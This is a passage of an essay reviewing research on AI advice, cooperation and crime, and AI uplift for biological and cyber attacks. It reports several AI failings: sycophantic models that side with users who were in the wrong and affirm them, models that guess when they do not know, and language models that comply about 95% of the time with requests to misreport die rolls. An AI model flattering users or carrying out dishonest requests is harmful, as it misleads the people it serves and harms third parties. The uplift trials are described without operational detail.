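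People may not realise that they are choosing badly, because bad advice can read just as well as good advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The laypeople liked all the chatbots about equally, and they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten lay raters are too few to establish much, but when people judge advice by how clear it sounds, there is little incentive to include awkward details.

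### Advice about one's own life

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that people do follow an AI's advice, though critics who stress weakness of will would expect them to hear good advice and ignore it. They asked 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, to pick a topic from health, careers or relationships. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

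Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, so part of the first figure may reflect how readily people say yes when asked. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who had called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it. People were slightly more likely to follow the advice if the model had access to their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%).

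But the advice didn't make people noticeably happier. Their well-being dipped briefly after the conversation, and at the follow-up Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between them and the people who had chatted about hobbies. Only 0.09% of the model's messages looked potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

The advice may still have been useful. One conversation is a small part of anyone's life, and general well-being changes slowly. Someone who takes good advice to leave a bad relationship may well feel worse three weeks later. A pleasant chat about gardening could also have cheered up the control group. Still, three-quarters of people acted on an AI's advice about their health, jobs and partners, and there is no sign that they benefited. We therefore can't say that they trusted the AI because it had helped them. But people don't do everything an AI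 suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), talking to ChatGPT-5.5 didn't change how much money people gave to charity.

### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to admit ignorance and wait, or ask somebody else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether AI makes it harder to admit ignorance. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because Step 3.5 Flash, a language model, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult the model.

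In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the second experiment, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer. Answering therefore made money on average only if a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, were right 17% of the time, and declined 2% of the time. People without it rated their confidence at about 38, were right 33% of the time, and declined 21% of the time. They also answered too often, but their confidence was much closer to their accuracy.

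Reminding people about the money before every question helped a little. With these reminders, people in the third experiment who had the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. In the fourth round of studies, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, as it does above many search results. People then declined 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them.

These questions were designed to draw wrong answers from AI, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got many of the questions right, though all the newer models tested failed on the hardest. A participant who assumed that an AI would know about films was making a reasonable guess, and by the definition of decision quality may even have decided well and been unlucky. But when money was at stake, people consulted the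 AI less often, about 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and got more answers right, so they seem to have had some doubts about the AI that they ignored when there was no money at stake.

### How often models guess

The experiment would have gone differently if the AI had said "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which asks them factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

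| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | November 2026 | 4% |

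The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions from the test in October, so small differences between figures from before and after that change mean little.

To see what the rate means for a user, suppose that two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40 and declines the rest, so a quarter of its 80 answers are wrong. The other gives wrong answers to only 4% of the 40, or one or two questions, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. Someone who can't check the answers is far safer with the second model, although both answer the same number correctly.

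Google cut the guessing rate from 88% to 4% in a year, so developers can greatly reduce guessing. But OpenAI's rate rose slightly between two versions released only months apart, so the problem won't necessarily disappear by itself. Withholding advice can also change how people respond to the advice an AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The advice was equally good in both cases. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about money accepted more advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it, while those who didn't tended to accept less. A more honest AI may therefore have less influence on the people who need advice most.

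### When the user can check

Trials with professionals have gone much better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases first alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 answers, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, or roughly 110 answers corrected and 22 made wrong. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took the correction 64% of the time. That left a good deal of the model's knowledge unused, but far less than in the trial with the public.

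Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied what physicians do with bad AI advice. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and how much medication to use to raise blood pressure. The researchers used a purpose-built model that compares each patient with similar past ones. Its advice was good overall but poor in complicated cases, so they gave 228 American critical care physicians six such cases.

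Physicians who always followed the model's recommendation would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it often picked a similar but better treatment. One said the AI made them think longer about the patient because it felt as though someone was judging the decision. On the film questions, by contrast, people stopped thinking once they saw an answer.

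AI can also help by staying silent most of the time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, describes a tool that OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on GPT-4o. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only if it detected a likely mistake. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. However, their patients were no more likely to say they felt better, and OpenAI was testing its own product. The same model did not help the British public, but in Nairobi a trained person had already collected the facts, and the patient's decision did not depend on the model's reply alone.

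Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found a similar result in law with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model somewhat newer than GPT-4o. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), they gave 127 law students legal tasks. o1-preview made the students substantially more productive on most of the tasks and deepened their analysis, but it also made them include more invented material. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that looks up real legal sources, also worked faster, and they included no more invented material than students without AI. People representing themselves in court would have more trouble than law students spotting an invented case.

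### What a better model would change

Newer models haven't been better at everything. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 medical cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or none. The best version was right 74% of the time. Newer versions were no better overall, though those that reason at length before answering were better at recognising when people could look after themselves. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after that test and may well do better, but their scores in mathematics aren't enough to show that they do.

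The best evidence on how much the outcome depends on the user comes from finance. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the message they would send to an AI for advice on spending and investing. They gave these messages to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and simulated what would happen to people who followed the replies from age 22. Most people would come closer to what economists recommend than they do now. Almost all would build up savings after 30, and over 99% would own shares, mostly in broad funds. The models rarely suggested gambling on a single company or on cryptocurrency.

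The advice was weaker on subtler points. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings, and it left retired people spending too little. This was partly because of how people asked. The same models gave better advice on spending when the researchers replaced people's own messages with a detailed one that set out the person's finances and asked for professional planning. Messages from people who knew less about finance also led to about 5% less wealth at retirement. Men and women got different advice on how much to put into shares, and about two-thirds of the difference came from what they asked. The other third came from the models, which gave different advice on the same question depending on whether it included "I am a man" or "I am a woman".

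This simulation assumes that people follow the advice, so it shows how good the advice is but not whether people would follow it. Choukhmane and colleagues suspect that users' questions will limit the quality of the advice even as models improve. That seems right for an AI that only responds to questions. An AI that interviewed its users would depend much less on how well they write, and could also remove most of the difference between the law students and their classmates.

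Developers can therefore fix more than the old trials suggest. Wrong answers, inconsistent answers and guessing are the model's fault, and failing to ask for missing facts is at least half its fault. Developers could also have the model give one clear recommendation with a reason, which would help people who have trouble choosing from a list. The sepsis physicians did better with a single recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid. But a single recommendation is safe only if the model is usually right, because a layperson has nothing to compare it with.

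Decisions also depend on what the user does with a good answer. Even with a better model, a pupil has to do her own practice, and a café owner has to find out whether customers care about price. A better model will also make copying more tempting and give people less reason to check its answers. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so they go wrong in 10% of their decisions. If a new model is wrong only 4% of the time and they stop checking, they go wrong in 4%. They are better off overall, even though they have become worse at noticing mistakes. But the remaining errors won't be spread evenly, and will include unusual illnesses and odd legal cases, where the model has little information to draw on and the user has even less.

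## Whether more capable people treat others better

An AI could correctly advise a café owner that watering down the milk would raise her profits. Whether she does it depends on how much she cares about her customers and whether she expects them to notice. The third step in the argument that AI will make the world better by informing people is that people's aims don't harm others. LeCun agreed with Lex Fridman that people are fundamentally good. His case would be stronger if people also treated others better as they became more capable, because AI might then improve their aims as well as their choices.

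### Cooperation that pays

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
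| You defect | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

If you play only once, you earn more by defecting, whatever your partner does. But if you both defect, you each get 25 instead of the 48 you would each get by cooperating.

Even a completely selfish player can do better by cooperating when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round there is a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so that a game lasts four rounds on average. If your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game, always cooperating earns you an expected 4 × 48 = 192. Always defecting earns you 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the three further rounds you can expect, or 125 in total, so you gain 67 by cooperating. If your partner always defects, you lose 13 by cooperating in the first round and defecting afterwards. Cooperating in the first round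 is therefore worth the risk if you think there is more than about a 16% chance that your partner will cooperate until you defect.

Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test and invited them back two days later to play many such games, with a new partner each time. They put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling them why. High and low scorers cooperated about equally often in the first few games, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating 80–90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

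Much of the gap came from what the researchers regard as mistakes. After a round in which both players cooperated, low scorers were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them much more later. Psychologists call this goal neglect, which means failing to apply a rule you know and could state. It resembles Aristotle's account of the man who eats the cake, and it fits Harris's claim that bad conduct often comes from bad thinking. In games where nobody could gain by breaking a successful arrangement, high and low scorers kept to it about equally well.

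Playing with high scorers also helped low scorers, who earned more in mixed sessions than they did among themselves. People in the mixed sessions cooperated about as often as in the high-scoring sessions, and the researchers saw no sign that high scorers were exploiting low scorers.

However, the high scorers don't seem to have been kinder. When asked why they had cooperated, they were no more likely than low scorers to say that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. Cooperation also stayed low in nearly all the high-scoring sessions when the chance of another round was only 50%, which by the same arithmetic meant a player needed to be about 38% sure of having a cooperative partner. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators". In a follow-up, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht,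 Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners.

These experiments compared people who already differed in ability, so they don't show what would happen if AI made someone more capable. But they do suggest that better understanding can increase cooperation that benefits the cooperator. A clever café owner with regular customers won't water down the milk, because they would go elsewhere. If her café is at a bus station and she will never see her customers again, being clever gives her no reason to be honest. She has to care about people to treat them well when they can give her nothing back.

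### Schooling and crime

Crime is a better test than a laboratory game, since the victims are real and usually can't reward the criminal for leaving them alone. American states changed their school attendance laws at different times. In *The Effect of Education on Crime*, Lochner and Moretti (2002) compared the men affected by these changes, using census records of who was in prison.

An extra year of school reduced the number of prisoners by 10 for every 10,000 white men and by 37 for every 10,000 black men. Finishing high school reduced arrests most for murder, assault and car theft.

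Because educated criminals might be better at staying out of prison, Lochner and Moretti also looked at a survey in which young men reported their own crimes. Those with more schooling reported fewer. Lochner and Moretti also found that states hadn't spent more on fighting crime when they raised the school leaving age. They estimate that the crime prevented by each additional male graduate saves society about $2,100, on top of what he gains himself.

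This is some of the best evidence that education benefits other people, but the benefit may have little to do with caring about them. Lochner and Moretti suggest that educated men earn more, so they lose more by going to prison, and that school may make people more patient, so future punishment deters them more. Schooling might also change what people want, but the data can't separate these explanations. Potential victims benefit whichever is correct, but the difference matters for predicting the effects of AI, because a chatbot can explain the penalty for car theft to a teenager without giving him a job he would be afraid to lose.

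### Pinker's escalator of reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks better reasoning has also made people care about those who can't repay them. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because of an "escalator of reason". If I want you to stop hurting me, I have to give you a reason, and "because I am me" won't persuade you. I need a rule you could accept too, and such a rule will also protect you from me. People who get used to thinking this way find it harder to explain why the rule shouldn't cover slaves, foreigners or animals.

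Pinker connects this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century. Scores rose most on tests of abstract reasoning, which people need to imagine themselves in somebody else's position. James Flynn, for whom the effect is named, used to tell a story about asking his father how he would feel if he woke up black. His father said it was the dumbest thing he had ever heard, because nobody had ever woken up black. Flynn thought people who won't consider a hypothetical question are hard to argue out of a prejudice.

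If Pinker is right, knowledge and reasoning do much more than help people make profitable deals. Critics dispute both the decline in violence and his explanation for it. Very large wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades can easily be luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to be a statistically clear change in the pattern of wars between states. This objection is much weaker against the centuries-long fall in western European murder rates, which historians generally accept.

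The timing also fits poorly with a link to IQ. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, long before mass schooling, and test scores were rising in the decades of the two world wars. Pinker credits stronger states, trade and wider sympathy as well as reason, which makes it hard to tell how much reason contributed. Some psychologists also doubt that the Flynn effect reflects a rise in general intelligence, since people may have become more familiar with the kind of puzzle the tests contain. Pinker explains convincingly how an argument can widen someone's concern for others, but the historical record doesn't show that this happens reliably as people get cleverer.

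### Educated killers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians and academics, including President George W. Bush, called for more aid or education to fight terrorism. Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found little reason to think this would work. They studied members of the military wing of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite organisation, who died between 1982 and 1994. Of the 78 whose schooling they could trace, 47% had attended secondary school or university, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of similar age. Much of the gap may exist because many of the fighters came from Beirut, where people have more schooling. Krueger and Malečková also cite Claude Berrebi's finding that Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians to have finished high school and gone to college.

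For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of nearly 500 violent Islamists from Muslim countries. Of the 207 whose university subject they could identify, 93 had studied engineering, several times the share one would expect. They suggest that many of these men were angry at failing to find the careers they had trained for, and that engineering may also attract people who like order and clear answers. Engineers were rare among left-wing extremists, while graduates in the humanities and social sciences were common.

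None of this shows that education makes people violent, because organisations choose whom to recruit. A Hamas leader told an interviewer that the group's biggest problem was the hordes of young men asking to go on suicide missions. Suppose 20% of a population of 100,000 are graduates, and one in 1,000 non-graduates volunteers for a violent group, compared with one in 2,000 graduates. The group has 80 volunteers without degrees and 10 with them. If it needs 20 people and prefers graduates, it will take all 10 graduates and 10 of the others. Half its members will be graduates, even though graduates were half as likely to volunteer. Krueger and Malečková make a similar point about selection and call much of their own evidence sketchy.

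Selection also makes the history of state atrocities harder to interpret. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, which controlled the Gestapo and the mobile killing squads, and found that about two-thirds had been to university and about a third had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who commanded the squad whose men shot more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar in two days, had two doctorates. But governments recruit senior officials from among the educated, so we would expect men of this rank to have degrees however they used their power. Many of the men who did the shooting had little schooling. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that shot at least 38,000 Jews, and very few of its men had stayed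 at school beyond 14 or 15.

To find out whether education made such men more or less willing to kill, we would need to compare them with similar people who had less education and the same opportunities. But the cases show that even a very good education doesn't reliably prevent people from doing great harm. Organisations that plan such harm may also value educated recruits for being better at carrying it out.

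These cases don't contradict the evidence on ordinary crime. If education keeps a young man from stealing cars by giving him a good job to lose, it won't restrain a man who is prepared to die, or an official whose career depends on organising deportations.

### Giving money away

An AI might still help by telling people what they could do for others. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* describes an experiment in which people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets for people the donors will never meet. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some got no advice. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

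On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of several pounds. The AI told people more about the charity than human advisers did and explained its recommendations more often. People found it much more convincing but didn't give more.

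The AI's advice depended on the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who had decided to keep most of the money would probably have heard that this was reasonable.

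### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to agree with and flatter the person asking. It matters most when the user has wronged somebody, because that person isn't there to give their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

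They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they talked to an approving or disapproving AI about a real conflict in their own lives. The approving replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

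These figures compare approval with disapproval. The experiments had no neutral condition, so we don't know how much of the difference came from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. If criticism did make them better, an honest AI could improve how people treat each other. The disapproving replies were more likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the difference.

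Unfortunately, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the AI that gave them. Companies that train models to please users therefore have a reason to keep the models sycophantic. Sycophancy may also lead people to consult AI instead of friends, who are more likely to know the person they quarrelled with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks or had no AI. Participants were still more willing to consult friends and family than the AI, but this preference was weaker among those who had a sycophantic AI than among those who had a neutral one, mainly because they felt the sycophantic AI understood them.

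Developers could instead build an AI that encourages generosity. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), 1,283 people played games in groups, deciding how much to contribute to a shared goal. Some had an AI assistant that urged them to contribute more, and others had one that urged them to contribute less. Both influenced people, but the selfish assistant had the stronger effect, and only its effect lasted throughout the game. However, the selfish assistant also asked for bigger changes. It typically suggested cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative one suggested adding one, so the result may not mean that people are easier to make selfish than generous.

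### Letting a machine do the cheating

AI can also make it easier to do something wrong without feeling responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report the results of ten die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and controlled the machine in one of three ways:

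| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. The dial let people get the machine to lie without asking it to. This gave them the same sort of moral wiggle room as people who avoid finding out what a stranger will be paid.

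Most people now give AI instructions in ordinary language, which seems to tempt them less to cheat. When participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked it of machines no more often than of people. Machines and people differed more in how often they obeyed. People told to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25–40% of the time, depending on the task, even though they earned more by obeying. The four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested complied about 95% of the time with the die rolls, and about 60% of the time in a task of reporting taxable income, where the tax went to the Red Cross.

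So a dishonest boss who once needed a willing employee may now be able to use an AI model instead. The models in these experiments, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and developers may have made newer ones more likely to refuse such requests. But the researchers found that general reminders about honesty had a limited effect. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls to the user's own instructions. This is practical for a tax program, whose makers know what users will be tempted to lie about, but much harder for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance everything people might ask it to do to others.

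## Whether AI adds more to attack than to defence

More capable people aren't reliably kinder, so some will use AI to hurt others, and the damage depends on whether anyone can stop them. LeCun expects good people with AI to hold off bad people with AI, and he doubts that a chatbot's instructions help would-be weapon-makers much. Researchers can check how much chatbots help by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually a search engine. It is harder to test whether defenders will hold off attackers, because each side keeps responding to the other, but there is already some evidence from computer security.

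### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of biological uplift, which took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

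Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that we can learn little from this about AI's effect on the whole workflow. The figures are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled people's odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

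The results for individual steps are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though it might have had no effect or more than doubled the chance. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little.

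Most specialists had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. Their median guess was that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without, and the virologists' guesses were the least accurate.

The survey also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's results. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group finished and 5% of the internet group did, the median rose to 0.7%. They evidently think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, since making novices five times as successful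 would roughly double the risk.

### Knowing and doing

AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of tests, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it.

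The newsletter *Novice Uplift?* puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which is less alarming than the multiple suggests, because even the assisted novices got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, as was also the case when members of the British public used models for medical advice.

A common explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily get from reading. Hong and colleagues' participants seem to have lacked it, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots won't change much, and LeCun is right that building a weapon takes more than instructions.

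But wrong advice also held the novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. Before any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis made failures of manual skill look more common than they were. It counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded, but many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, and the 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group.

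Some of the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that newer models also cope better with badly written questions. This makes the 2025 result much less reassuring about the models people use now. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that inexperience was never a strong safeguard because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

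*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a later study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a search engine or an AI model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used, and confirmed a material improvement with AI only for radiological weapons. That is mildly good news about biology, but carrying out an attack takes much more than a written plan, and the study covers only one company's model before release.

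Trials will always lag behind the technology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial. Companies released four new leading models during the trial. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, and thinks a shortage of people able to run them is a bigger obstacle than the cost, which was $1.9 million for the first one.

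### The trained few

Many biosecurity researchers think novices are the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Like beginners, the struggling business owners in Kenya had trouble recognising bad answers, and they acted on the wrong parts of the AI's advice.

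There are far more novices than experts, though. Suppose one American in a million would start an epidemic if they could. That makes about 300 people, but we should expect only 0.2 among the 200,000 people with biology doctorates. A willing expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

That may well be true, because a novice's chance could be close to zero. The sum also depends on experts being as rarely willing to attack as everyone else, but groups recruit experts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had scientists with graduate degrees. The FBI concluded that an American army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If experts benefit from a model before novices do, a trial that measures only novices' success will reveal the danger late.

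The evidence on trained people comes from written tests, mostly run by AI companies. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, but either gain could have been due to chance. Two years later, Anthropic found a clearer effect when it tested biologists with doctoral-level training. Those using AI models, including Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans had flaws that would have kept them from fully working. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thought the model fell short of helping them create new kinds of weapon, but was less sure of this than about earlier models.

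The most important evidence would come from a randomised trial of trained biologists in a real laboratory, but nobody seems to have published one. A METR writer wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but admits that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

Defenders in biology do best when they act before a pathogen escapes, because vaccines take a long time to develop. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and in 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering it, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work partly on speeding up the discovery of medicines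 and vaccines. Both measures support LeCun's view that defenders can use technology too, but the DNA rules restrict access, which his argument implies should be unnecessary.

### Breaking into computers

LeCun's argument should be stronger for computer security, because a software company can send a fix to a million customers overnight, and a business with good backups can often recover from an attack.

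*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial of AI help with hacking, and its results were much like those of the biology trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. AI helped novices most with getting started.

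That trial used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and within a year the newest models hardly needed a person's help. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's models attack its hardest simulated company network. The institute had given the network strong defences and hadn't planted any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the test doesn't show that the models could evade a skilled security team.

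Real attacks have increased, but they are much cruder than that. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with automated hacking software that legitimate security testers had built to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 host computers running such tools.

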